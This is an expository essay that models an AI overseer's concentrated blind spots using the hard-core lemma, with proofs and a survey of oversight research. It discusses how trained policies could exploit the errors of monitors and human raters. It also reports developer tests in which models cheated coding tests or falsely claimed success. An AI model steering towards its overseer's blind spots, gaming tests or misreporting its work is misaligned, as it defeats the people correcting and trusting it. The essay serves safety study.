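# Hard-core sets as a model for concentrated blind spots in an AI overseer

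## Overseers, failure rates and judging tasks

In AI safety, an overseer is a person, an AI model or a combination of both that judges whether another AI system's output is acceptable. The simplest measure of an overseer is its failure rate. An overseer with a failure rate of 1% gives the wrong verdict on one ordinary case in a hundred. This average doesn't show whether the mistakes are spread over all cases or concentrated in a blind spot, a small region where the overseer does little better than guessing. The difference matters most when an AI system learns from the overseer's verdicts, because training could push the system towards the cases that the overseer gets wrong. The hard-core lemma, a theorem from complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require), gives conditions under which all overseers in a class must share such a region.

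Some outputs need no overseer because a short program can check them, such as the result of a game of Go. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, observed that most useful tasks lack such an automatic check, so people supply the training signal by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. They also pointed to work "beyond human scale", such as managing the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot take in enough to judge what an AI system did. Judging can also fail on much smaller tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who judge code by reading it and cannot tell whether it will run. "Scalable oversight" is the usual name for attempts to get sound verdicts in such cases. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*,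 define it as the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

AI systems also quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) noted from their work at OpenAI in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code), and that the reviewer is part of the same Codex model that writes code. Such a reviewer may know as much as the code's author, but a skilled overseer can still be weak if it has too little time or computation for each item.

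### Verdicts as training signal and as filter

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the best-known way of training on verdicts. Developers first use people's judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts what the judges would prefer. They then use its scores to change the policy, the AI system being judged. Reinforcement learning makes the policy's high-scoring outputs more likely. In rejection sampling, the policy writes several answers and the developers train it on the best-scoring ones. With either method, an error in the verdicts can become part of what the policy learns.

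An overseer's verdict can also decide whether an output is allowed through. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked users before it ran commands. In its auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow each command instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two overseers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so programmers guarding their own files might do better. Real users approve 97% of the prompts they see, though most of those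 commands are probably safe.

### Notation

Let x stand for an item: everything the overseer sees when it gives one verdict, such as a user's request together with the command that the policy proposes. A distribution D gives each possible item its probability of turning up. The true label f(x) is +1 if the item is acceptable and −1 if it is not. An overseer is a function c, and c(x) is its verdict on x. Its failure rate is the probability of a wrong verdict on an item from D:

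δ = Pr[c(x) ≠ f(x)]

The label f(x) is an idealization because it assumes that every task has a right answer, whether or not anyone can find it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. To measure δ, somebody must also know f(x) on the sampled items. A reader raised this difficulty in a comment on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AISI post about flaws in human judgement. The reply was that teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce better answers to compare against, which provides some information about the error rate if the distribution is also known.

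The failure rate also combines false acceptances, where the overseer accepts an unacceptable item, with false rejections, where it rejects an acceptable one, although the two have very different consequences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from ordinary traffic, and wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, these rates would give an overall failure rate of about 0.42%, nearly all of it false rejections. A filter that approved everything would have a failure rate of only 0.1%. A low δ on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence about how an overseer handles the dangerous items.

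Theorems about hardness concern a class of overseers, C, which contains every function c within some limit, including functions that nobody has built. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) gives two examples: machine-learning models of one architecture, and Boolean circuits up to a given size. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) that turns a string of bits into an answer, and its size is the number of gates. One can unroll any computation with a fixed input length and a limited number of steps into such a circuit. Longer computations generally give larger circuits, so size measures how much computation an overseer uses to reach a verdict.

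A judging task is δ-hard for C if every overseer in C is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the items from D. Finding one overseer with a 1% failure rate does not show that the task is 1%-hard, because another overseer of the same size might do better.

### Two overseers with the same failure rate

Two imaginary overseers can have the same failure rate but distribute their errors differently. The uniform overseer errs with probability 1% on every item. The concentrated overseer is always right on 98% of items and flips a coin on the remaining 2%, a region S. Its failure rate is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, the same as the uniform overseer's. A region's density is its share of D, so S has density 2%, twice the failure rate it causes.

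An accuracy test that only counts errors cannot distinguish these two overseers. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 items at random from D, knows the true label of each, and asks the overseer for one verdict per item. With either overseer, each draw has an independent 1% chance of producing an error, so the number of errors has the same distribution in both cases, with a mean of ten. Counting errors in a larger sample does not help. Looking at which items the overseer got wrong might. If S consists of all commands in one obscure programming language, ten errors in that language will stand out, but if S has no simple description, the errors will look unrelated.

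Asking the overseer twice about each item also helps, provided it uses fresh randomness each time. The uniform overseer errs on both runs for one item in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), and the concentrated overseer does so for one in 200 (0.02 × 1/4), or about five items in the auditor's sample.

The two overseers' failure rates can differ widely when the items no longer come from D. If a share q of the items falls in S, the concentrated overseer's failure rate is q/2, which is 1% when q is 2%, 25% when half the items fall in S, and 50% when all of them do. The uniform overseer's failure rate stays at 1% whatever the mix.

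*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes the natural distribution of items, which an overseer sees when nobody is optimizing against its verdicts, from the induced distribution, which it sees once training has optimized a policy on those verdicts. The post introduces these terms for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. It notes that developers can infer the induced distribution from the trained systems' behaviour but may not know the natural one. A failure rate measured on the natural distribution carries over to the induced one only under some further assumption about where the errors lie.

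### Random and recurring errors

Real overseers do not always give the same verdict on the same item. If p(x) is the probability, over repeated runs, that the verdict on x is wrong, then the failure rate δ is the average of p(x) over D. An error is random if it occurs on some runs but not others, so that p(x) is not close to 0 or 1, and recurring if it occurs on every run or nearly every run, so that p(x) is at or near 1.

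In the running example, the overseer could flip a fresh coin on each run, which makes p(x) equal to 1/2 throughout S. It could also flip once for each item and keep the result, in which case p(x) is 1 on half of S and 0 on the other half. A single pass over the items gives a 1% failure rate in both cases, but asking twice reveals disagreement only if the coin is fresh. The overseers that Gopalan and colleagues study are fixed functions, as they are in the hard-core lemma generally. For a fixed function, "no better than a coin flip" means right on about half the items in a region, not that the verdict on any one item changes between runs.

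AI judges' verdicts show a good deal of random variation, and some questions produce much more of it than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict on that question. One model gave the same verdict every time on eight questions, and the other did so on ten. Each model also had eight questions on which it departed from its majority verdict more than a fifth of the time. The study is small, and it probably overstates the noise in everyday judging because Yagubyan picked pairs of nearly equal quality and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so a preference for whichever answer came first could look like randomness.

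AI judges can still change their verdicts between runs at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick its most probable next word every time and should in principle remove the variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges at this setting, ten times each, on identical comparisons from standard benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped its verdict at a rate of 4.9% overall and about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight was affected. On the same benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%.

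So the noise is concentrated on a minority of items, somewhat as it is in the concentrated overseer. But these flip rates compare a judge's answers only with each other, not with f(x). Haiku's consistency is compatible with any failure rate, since a judge that makes the same mistake every time never flips.

People are known to make steady errors of this kind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead them to make systematic errors when they check models more capable than themselves. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Asking the same physicist again would not have helped, and a second physicist would most likely have agreed with the first.

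The notation also fits people less well than it fits models. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Their chance of error depended on what they had already seen in the session, so for a human overseer, either p(x) is an average over such circumstances or the item x includes them.

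*universality and security amplification* makes a related distinction for AI agents, between a failure that occurs in one copy by chance and a failure that the situation causes. The proposals called reliability amplification and security amplification start from this distinction.

### Iterated amplification and chained calls

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018 as a way to build a stronger overseer from many calls to a weaker one. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current AI model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the next round starts from the improved model. In their experiments, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The method worked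 on these problems, but the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions in the same way.

Small failure rates matter more in such a scheme because a single answer now depends on many calls. CeSIA's AI safety textbook gives the example of ten decisions that each fail 1% of the time, where any one failure ruins the result. The chance of failure is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With a hundred decisions it is 63%. Engels and colleagues likewise multiply the steps' chances of success for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed.

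The textbook calculation treats the failures as independent. Its result of 9.6% is correct for the uniform overseer, but it is correct for the concentrated overseer only if the ten subquestions are unrelated draws from D. Subquestions of one question tend to resemble each other, so suppose instead that either all ten fall in S or none do, and that each call on S errs independently with probability 1/2. Then 98% of questions get a sound answer, and the other 2% each fail with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The chain's average failure rate is about 2%, much lower than the uniform overseer's 9.6%, but a wrong answer is almost certain for any question whose subquestions fall in S.

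## Three views of an overseer's rare failures

Researchers disagree about how much a 1% failure rate matters once an AI system trains on the overseer's verdicts. Some treat the rare failures as noise that training averages out. Others expect the failures to follow patterns that training will exploit. A third view is that the danger depends on how hard the failures are to find. The same researcher may hold more than one of these views. Paul Christiano, who helped devise iterated amplification, argued for a version of the first view and for the third within a week in October 2016.

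### Failures as noise

Christiano observed that reinforcement learning already gives some protection against an unreliable overseer. He wrote that if the overseer fails with probability 1%, "this only changes the reward function by 0.01", and the trained agent should still avoid highly undesirable actions.

A short calculation supports the remark. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let r(a) be the reward that a sound overseer would give to action a. The real overseer fails with probability δ, and then gives some other reward u(a), also between 0 and 1. The expected reward is

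r′(a) = (1 − δ) r(a) + δ u(a)

This differs from r(a) by at most δ. With δ at 0.01, a disastrous action with true reward 0 earns at most 0.01 on average, even if every failure favours it, and an excellent action with true reward 1 earns at least 0.99. A policy that maximizes r′ earns a true reward at most δ/(1 − δ), or about 0.0101, below that of the best action. The failures can therefore reverse the ranking of two actions only when their true rewards are nearly equal.

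Christiano qualified this by noting that real training finds only an approximately optimal policy. Such a policy may still make bad decisions, and the risk can grow when developers combine many calls to it into a larger system.

A second argument for treating failures as noise comes from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) mixed correctly labelled training images with randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used as many as 100 random labels for every correct one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 from guessing, yet a convolutional network trained on this data still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels per correct one.

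The random labels do little harm because they push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all push the same way. But the network needs a larger training set. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one. An overseer's 1% failure rate seems small compared with a training set in which 89% of the labels are wrong.

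Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved a theoretical counterpart in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Label noise is symmetric if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. They showed that, with K classes, classifiers whose estimates converge to the true probabilities as data accumulates will approach the best achievable accuracy, as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. An overseer has two possible verdicts, so the limit for oversight would be one half.

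### The premise that failures ignore the input

Both arguments assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on the item. The reward calculation holds only if the overseer fails with probability at most δ on every action, including each disastrous one. Christiano's formal model builds in this assumption by treating an unreliable agent as a mixture of two policies, an aligned one that runs with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one that runs with probability ε. The policy is drawn at random before any question arrives, so no question can raise the probability of failure above ε.

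More recent theory sometimes makes the same assumption explicitly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) analyses a penalty that grows as several overseers' scores for an action move away from their scores for a reference action. By one of its lemmas, if overseer i's score is never off by more than σᵢ, for any action in any situation, the total penalty is off by at most twice the sum of the σᵢ. Five overseers with errors of at most 0.01 each could shift the penalty by no more than 0.10. If 0.01 were only the average error, the lemma would give no guarantee about any particular action.

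Rolnick and colleagues assumed that label errors came from a random process, not an adversary. In their experiments, a noisy label could depend on the correct class "but not on the image itself".

The reward calculation holds exactly for the uniform overseer introduced earlier. With the concentrated overseer, an unacceptable output in the coin-flip region S earns an average reward of 1/2 instead of 0, which is fifty times the maximum change the calculation allows. A policy that can reliably produce acceptable outputs elsewhere still earns 1 for them, so it gains nothing by moving into S. Moving there raises the average reward only for a policy whose honest attempts succeed less than half the time. If the overseer instead flips once per item and keeps the result, half of the unacceptable items in S always earn the same full reward as acceptable outputs.

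The same overseers illustrate when noisy labels are harmless. A learner with unlimited data that predicts the overseer's most frequent verdict on each item will be right wherever p(x), the overseer's chance of error on that item, is below one half. It therefore makes no errors when trained on the uniform overseer, and becomes more accurate than the overseer itself. If it is trained on the concentrated overseer with a fixed coin, it reproduces every mistake and keeps the 1% failure rate. With a fresh coin, the verdicts in S contain no information about which answer is correct.

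One experiment by Rolnick and colleagues came near this boundary. They used twenty noisy labels per correct one and skewed the noise towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the favoured wrong label was about as common as the correct one, and then fell to roughly half. Both sides of the argument have claimed this result as support. Critics of the noise view point out that in a systematic human error, the wrong answer is the most common one. Its defenders answer that labels skewed towards one wrong class are also a regular error, and that the networks learned well despite them. Both readings fit the data, because the experiment never made the wrong label more common than the right one.

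Real learners also generalize from one item to another, so a network might override an overseer's mistake on one item because it has seen many similar items judged correctly. Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels give this idea some support. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, though it also copies many of the teacher's mistakes. From a rough reading of the published charts, a critic of the noise view estimated that the student agreed with the weak model on about 70% of the language questions the weak model got wrong. Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway, because two models can independently get the same hard question wrong.

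A reader challenged this premise when Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification reappeared online in 2019. The scheme has several copies of an agent vote on each other's proposals, and the reader noted that it requires a small probability of failure on any given input. On a question where the agent is very likely to fail, the reader wrote, the vote would make failure even more likely. The reader also asked why failures would be independent of the input. If some inputs almost always cause failure, the assumption is wrong, and if the agent only ever sees inputs small and safe enough to rule this out, it is hard to see where the remaining 1% chance of failure comes from. Random variation in a model's outputs could be one source. Some AI judges do change their verdicts between runs, but they vary far more on some questions than on others.

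Google DeepMind researchers make a similar distinction between average and rare cases in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They expect limited human oversight to be enough to prevent harm in the average case. They write that it might not prevent serious harm from rare failures, particularly on inputs unlike those the system trained on. They discuss having cheaper AI models do much of the judging, which could cover far more inputs than people can. These judges would be less accurate than the expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge. Wider coverage helps with dangerous inputs that nobody would otherwise have examined, but not with inputs that the judge examines and gets wrong.

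### Failures as targets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the noise model in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns accurately from their feedback therefore learns the errors too, because predicting what people will say includes predicting when they will be wrong. If the system then searches for whatever would score highest, it will favour cases that people mistakenly score highly.

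Christiano described the same mechanism in 2015 with two imaginary systems for labelling videos. One identifies what a video contains, and the other predicts which label a person would give it. They agree on nearly all ordinary videos but disagree on a video that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. If the offer would sway a person, the second system answers "apple", and a powerful search for the video with the highest apple score could find such bribes.

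A separate item in Yudkowsky's list explains why more feedback would not expose the problem. An output that deceives the operators produces the same reward signal as an output that deserves the reward. In the notation for overseers, the training signal depends only on c(x), not on f(x).

Yudkowsky argues for this but reports no measurements. The weakest point of his argument is the step from learning to searching. In his wording, people die if a system perfectly learns and perfectly maximizes what human operators reward, but actual training does neither. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human text, adjust it by a limited amount, often penalize it for drifting too far from where it started, and can stop early. Critics think these details determine the outcome. Defenders reply that predicting a rater's mistakes is not especially hard to learn, and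 that knowledge of people gained from text makes it easier.

The claim also gives only limited support to a hard-core model of oversight, because it concerns "compactly describable" errors. Suppose an overseer is always wrong on a region that a short program can recognize. Reversing the overseer's verdict whenever the program detects that region would make a better overseer. The new overseer is only slightly larger than the old one, so unless the old one was already at the size limit, both belong to the same class and the class does not share the blind spot. A region where every overseer of a given size fails therefore cannot have such a simple description. Errors of the kind Yudkowsky describes would be easy to exploit but also, in principle, to repair once noticed.

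In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI developed the argument about optimization for a more specific setting. They consider a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research into making their successors safe. The plan's final product is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so the argument does not depend on sabotage.

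The assessment requires judgement calls that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about an agent's behaviour after release. If developers train the agents on human approval, training will discourage the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. As Bowkis and colleagues write, "any errors are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". In physics, later experiments tend to expose such mistakes, but an assessment that wrongly declares an agent safe could lead to its release before anybody finds the error.

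Suppose that an agent makes 100 obvious errors, each of which reviewers catch with probability 90%, and 100 subtle ones, each of which they catch with probability 10%. One round of review removes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. This halves the total, but 90 of the 100 remaining errors are subtle. A second round with the same probabilities would catch only 18 of those 100 errors, whereas the first caught half of the original 200. Selecting against visible errors therefore makes the remaining errors harder to catch on average, but it does not by itself increase the number of undetected errors. That number would grow only if training rewarded the agent for producing more subtle errors than it otherwise would.

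Bowkis and colleagues write only that optimization pressure "could" make errors harder to spot over time, and that AI-generated research may contain more errors than comparable human work. They report no experiment that tests either claim. The figures they cite come from developers' own tests of two models released earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These rates show that models produce bad work meant to pass as good, but not that the bad work is concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors of this kind are fairly easy to catch.

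They propose experiments that would come closer. In one, non-specialists would supervise work that specialists can mark, and the specialists' marks would serve as the true labels. In another, one team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers and a second team would try to find them with AI help, producing a catalogue of the errors that escape detection. The first design could measure how a reviewer's miss rate changes as an agent trains on that reviewer's approval.

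### Failures that are hard to find

Christiano's proposal for security amplification addresses inputs on which an agent fails almost every time, which reliability amplification cannot handle. The task is to use a policy A to build a more secure policy A⁺, for which bad inputs, meaning those with an unacceptably high chance of failure, are less prevalent. Christiano preferred to measure prevalence by how difficult it is to find a bad input, rather than by the probability that a random input is bad. He reasoned that if finding one is exponentially difficult, nobody will encounter any in practice.

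In a later discussion he described the goal as a policy that very probably behaves acceptably on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. One can write this as a condition on every distribution D′ that some process could produce at a cost of at most T:

Pr[A fails on x] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D′

The natural distribution is one such D′, so the condition implies a low failure rate on ordinary cases. The induced distribution is another, as long as T is large enough to include training the policy that produces it.

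In one of Christiano's examples, the difficulty of finding a bad input depends on what the attacker knows, even though the density of bad inputs stays the same. An agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker who knows only that some three-word phrase has this effect, and guesses from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has a trillion candidates to search, while one who knows the phrase needs one attempt. Christiano wrote that aggressive optimization for human approval would probably "zoom in on the unreasonable part of the space". He hoped to make the search harder with meta-execution, in which many copies of an agent each handle a small piece of the input, though he later added that this could not work on its own.

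His measure needs adjusting for an overseer that fails 1% of the time. Random draws from D land in a region with a density of 2% once every 50 items on average, so a policy doesn't have to search for it. The hard part is landing there much more often than that, or knowing when it has. "Difficult to find" then has to mean that no feasible process can produce items of which far more than 2% lie in S. A common region can meet this condition if nothing the policy can compute distinguishes its members from other items.

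How hard a failure is to find also depends on who is searching. Christiano said he would be satisfied with security against adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. This requirement is relative to a budget, as is the definition of an overseer class. He suggested training against red teams, groups who attack a system to find its flaws. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI safety, doubted that this could meet even the limited target. He argued that a future AI with different abilities may find kinds of flaw that no red team could, and that the people who train the red teams will not recognize every serious failure they see. Christiano replied that he had nothing close to a solution but did see a plausible approach.

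In 2025 Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI turned a related idea into an explicit assumption about human judges. Their institute's plan for showing that debate can train a safe system, *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, lists "good human input" among its conditions. Hilton and Irving asked what "good" could mean if people make systematic mistakes. Their candidate is that the judge H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ:

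Pr[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

The errors may all lie in one region, and nobody needs to know where they are. The assumption about the judge is therefore much weaker than the noise view's, but the protocol must reach a sound conclusion wherever the errors are. Hilton and Irving sketched a debate rule for this purpose that lets one debater overrule the judge's answers on a fraction ε of questions.

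The difficulty is the choice of μ. If μ is the natural distribution, the questions people ordinarily receive, the assumption may be plausible, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards strange questions, most of which fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. If training makes no question more than M times as likely as it was under μ, the judge's failure rate on the distribution induced by training is at most Mε. With ε at 1%, a tenfold shift allows a failure rate of up to 10%, and a hundredfold shift removes the guarantee. If μ is instead the induced distribution, developers can observe the questions, but they must still assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly, and further training can change the questions again.

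A reader of their proposal raised a problem that arises even when μ is known. If the human judge is replaced with an oracle that reports whether a computer program will ever halt, and the debate is about one program, only a tiny share of the oracle's possible answers bear on that program. An assumption that tolerates errors on a small share of questions therefore tolerates errors on every question that matters here. A low ε over a broad range of questions may give little assurance about any one decision. Asked how to choose ε, Irving replied that one option is to raise it until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little. This sets ε by how much error still allows useful work, rather than by what is safe, and he called it less than ideal.

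### Three cruxes

The three views differ mainly on whether the overseer's errors are concentrated, whether a policy can find them, and whether aggregation removes them. Someone could accept that the errors are concentrated and still be optimistic that a policy won't find them and that aggregation will remove them.

The noise view requires p(x) to stay small on every item that matters, which no average can establish. Yudkowsky and Bowkis expect human errors to follow patterns, and the history of science contains examples of shared mistakes, but those examples don't show how much of the total error such mistakes account for. The hard-core lemma concerns a stricter kind of concentration, in which replacing one overseer with another of similar size would not help. No published work appears to apply the lemma explicitly to AI oversight. Bowkis and colleagues come closest in subject, but they argue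 from how training selects errors, not from computational hardness.

Whether a policy can find the errors depends on its budget, the feedback it receives and whether the region where they occur has a pattern it can learn. If the region has no simple description, a policy with no more computing power than the overseer might be unable to aim for it, though a much more capable policy might do so easily. Although they reach different conclusions, Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect strong optimization for approval to reach inputs that people misjudge. Christiano thought it plausible that developers could make such inputs harder to find faster than policies got better at finding them. Yudkowsky's argument rules out this possibility because it assumes a perfect maximizer.

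Aggregation means combining several verdicts into one. It works well when the errors are independent, which is the assumption behind Christiano's vote among copies. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each support the claim that a new agent is safe. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if the papers share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were, that probability is at least 5%. Adding ten more papers built on the same assumption would not bring it below 5%.

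## The hard-core lemma, its proof and an example

A limit on computation can make a whole class of overseers fail on the same items, even if they share no false assumption. The hard-core lemma describes failures of this kind. Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist, proved it in 1995 while studying functions that are hard to compute on average. His theorem is about Boolean circuits, so applying it to overseers is an inference.

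Every individual overseer has a region where it does no better than a coin flip. Kumar (2025) points out in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* that one can construct such a region by taking all the items a circuit gets wrong and adding an equal number that it gets right. For an overseer with a failure rate of 1%, this region has density 2%, and the overseer is right on exactly half of it. But a second overseer with errors elsewhere may do very well on that region, so the region need not be a blind spot for the whole class.

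### The two cases

The lemma is easier to prove if items can belong to a region partially. A weighting μ gives each item x a number μ(x) between 0 and 1, and its density is the average weight, E[μ(x)], over items from D. A region is then a weighting that gives 1 to the items inside it and 0 to all others. An overseer's accuracy under μ is the weighted share of items that it judges correctly:

acc(c, μ) = E[μ(x) · 1[c(x) = f(x)]] / E[μ(x)]

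The term 1[c(x) = f(x)] equals 1 when the verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong.

Let δ be a failure rate and ε a small margin. In Gopalan and colleagues' version of the lemma, for every distribution D, labelling f and class C, at least one of two cases holds.

In the easy case, a committee judges the items well. Some average c̄ of O(log(1/δ)/ε²) overseers from C, combined with a threshold t, satisfies

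Pr[sign(c̄(x) − t) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ

Verdicts are +1 or −1, so c̄(x) is the margin of the committee's vote. The committee accepts x if the margin is above t. The O(·) leaves out a constant factor.

In the hard case, there is a weighting μ with

E[μ(x)] ≥ 2δ, and acc(c, μ) ≤ 1/2 + ε for every c in C

Complexity theorists usually assume that no committee of that size reaches an accuracy of 1 − δ, which rules out the easy case, so the hard case must hold.

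In the hard case, about half of the region's items must be unacceptable, because nearly any class includes an overseer that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, and neither can be right on more than 1/2 + ε of the region. If the region has density 2%, its unacceptable items make up about 1% of all traffic. If only one item in a thousand is unacceptable, the region's density cannot be much above 0.2%.

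Gopalan and colleagues describe the hard case in terms of noise. Suppose we keep the true labels inside a hard-core region and replace every label outside it with a coin flip. The overseers in C then can't tell the full set of labels from coin flips, except by the small margin ε. This is why a task with such a region must be hard. If the region has density 2%, the coin flips cover the other 98% of items and change the label on 49% of all items. Every overseer disagrees with about 50% of the resulting labels. The noise can account for at most 49 percentage points, so every overseer must be wrong about the true label on at least about 1% of items.

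### A proof by a game

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper contains a second proof, by Noam Nisan, that treats the lemma as a two-player game. The version here gives a density of δ, half the best possible value. It assumes finitely many items, and it takes ε to be below 1/2 because the hard case is trivial otherwise.

A recruiter picks an overseer c from C. At the same time, an examiner picks a weighting μ with density at least δ. The recruiter's score is acc(c, μ). Without the density requirement, the examiner could put all the weight on one item that c gets wrong. The requirement is equivalent to letting the examiner multiply any item's probability by at most 1/δ, which is 100 when δ is 1%.

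Both players may choose at random. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that the game has a value v with two properties. The recruiter has a mixture of overseers whose average accuracy is at least v under every permitted weighting, and the examiner has a weighting under which no overseer's accuracy is above v. (If the examiner mixes several weightings, the result obeys the same cap, so it amounts to a single weighting.)

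In the hard case, where v is at most 1/2 + ε, the examiner's weighting has density at least δ and no overseer has accuracy above 1/2 + ε under it. This completes the proof.

Suppose instead that v is above 1/2 + ε. The recruiter then has one mixture whose accuracy is above 1/2 + ε under every permitted weighting, though there may be no single overseer in C with this property. Let a(x) be the probability that an overseer drawn from this mixture is right on x. Call an item weak if a(x) ≤ 1/2 + ε/2, and let w be the density of the weak items.

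The weak items must be rare. If w were δ or more, the examiner could put all the weight on them and hold the mixture to 1/2 + ε/2, which contradicts the choice of mixture. So w is below δ. Now let the examiner give weight 1 to the weak items and spread the remaining δ − w evenly over all the others. Even if the mixture is always right on the others, its accuracy is at most

[w(1/2 + ε/2) + (δ − w)] / δ

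This must still exceed 1/2 + ε, so w < δ(1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε), which is less than (1 − ε)δ.

The last step replaces the mixture, which may involve a vast number of overseers, with a committee of limited size. Draw k overseers independently from the mixture and let them decide by majority. On an item that is not weak, each member is right with probability above 1/2 + ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, the majority fails on such an item with probability at most exp(−kε²/2). Setting

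k = (2/ε²) ln(1/(εδ))

rounded up, makes this probability at most εδ. Even if the committee gets every weak item wrong, its expected failure rate is below (1 − ε)δ + εδ = δ. At least one possible committee does as well as the average, so some committee of k overseers has a failure rate below δ. That is the easy case, with t = 0.

When δ is 1%, k is 1,382 for ε = 0.1 and about 184,000 for ε = 0.01. The proof shows that a committee or a weighting exists but gives no practical way to find either.

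### From density δ to density 2δ

According to *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009), Impagliazzo asked whether the density could be twice as large. About ten years later, Thomas Holenstein proved the lemma with density 2δ in *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement* (2004). Later papers usually cite the result with the date 2005. Holenstein needed the larger set for a problem in cryptography, where two parties have an unreliable way of agreeing on a secret bit and want to build a secure one from it.

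The density cannot go much higher. Every overseer in the class errs on at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of a hard-core region. If the region has density ρ, the overseer's overall failure rate is therefore at least ρ(1/2 − ε), even if it makes no mistakes elsewhere, as *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) explains. So if some overseer in the class has a failure rate of δ, then ρ is at most 2δ/(1 − 2ε), which is close to 2δ when ε is small. The concentrated overseer from earlier, with a failure rate of 1% and a coin-flip region of density 2%, is exactly at the 2δ limit.

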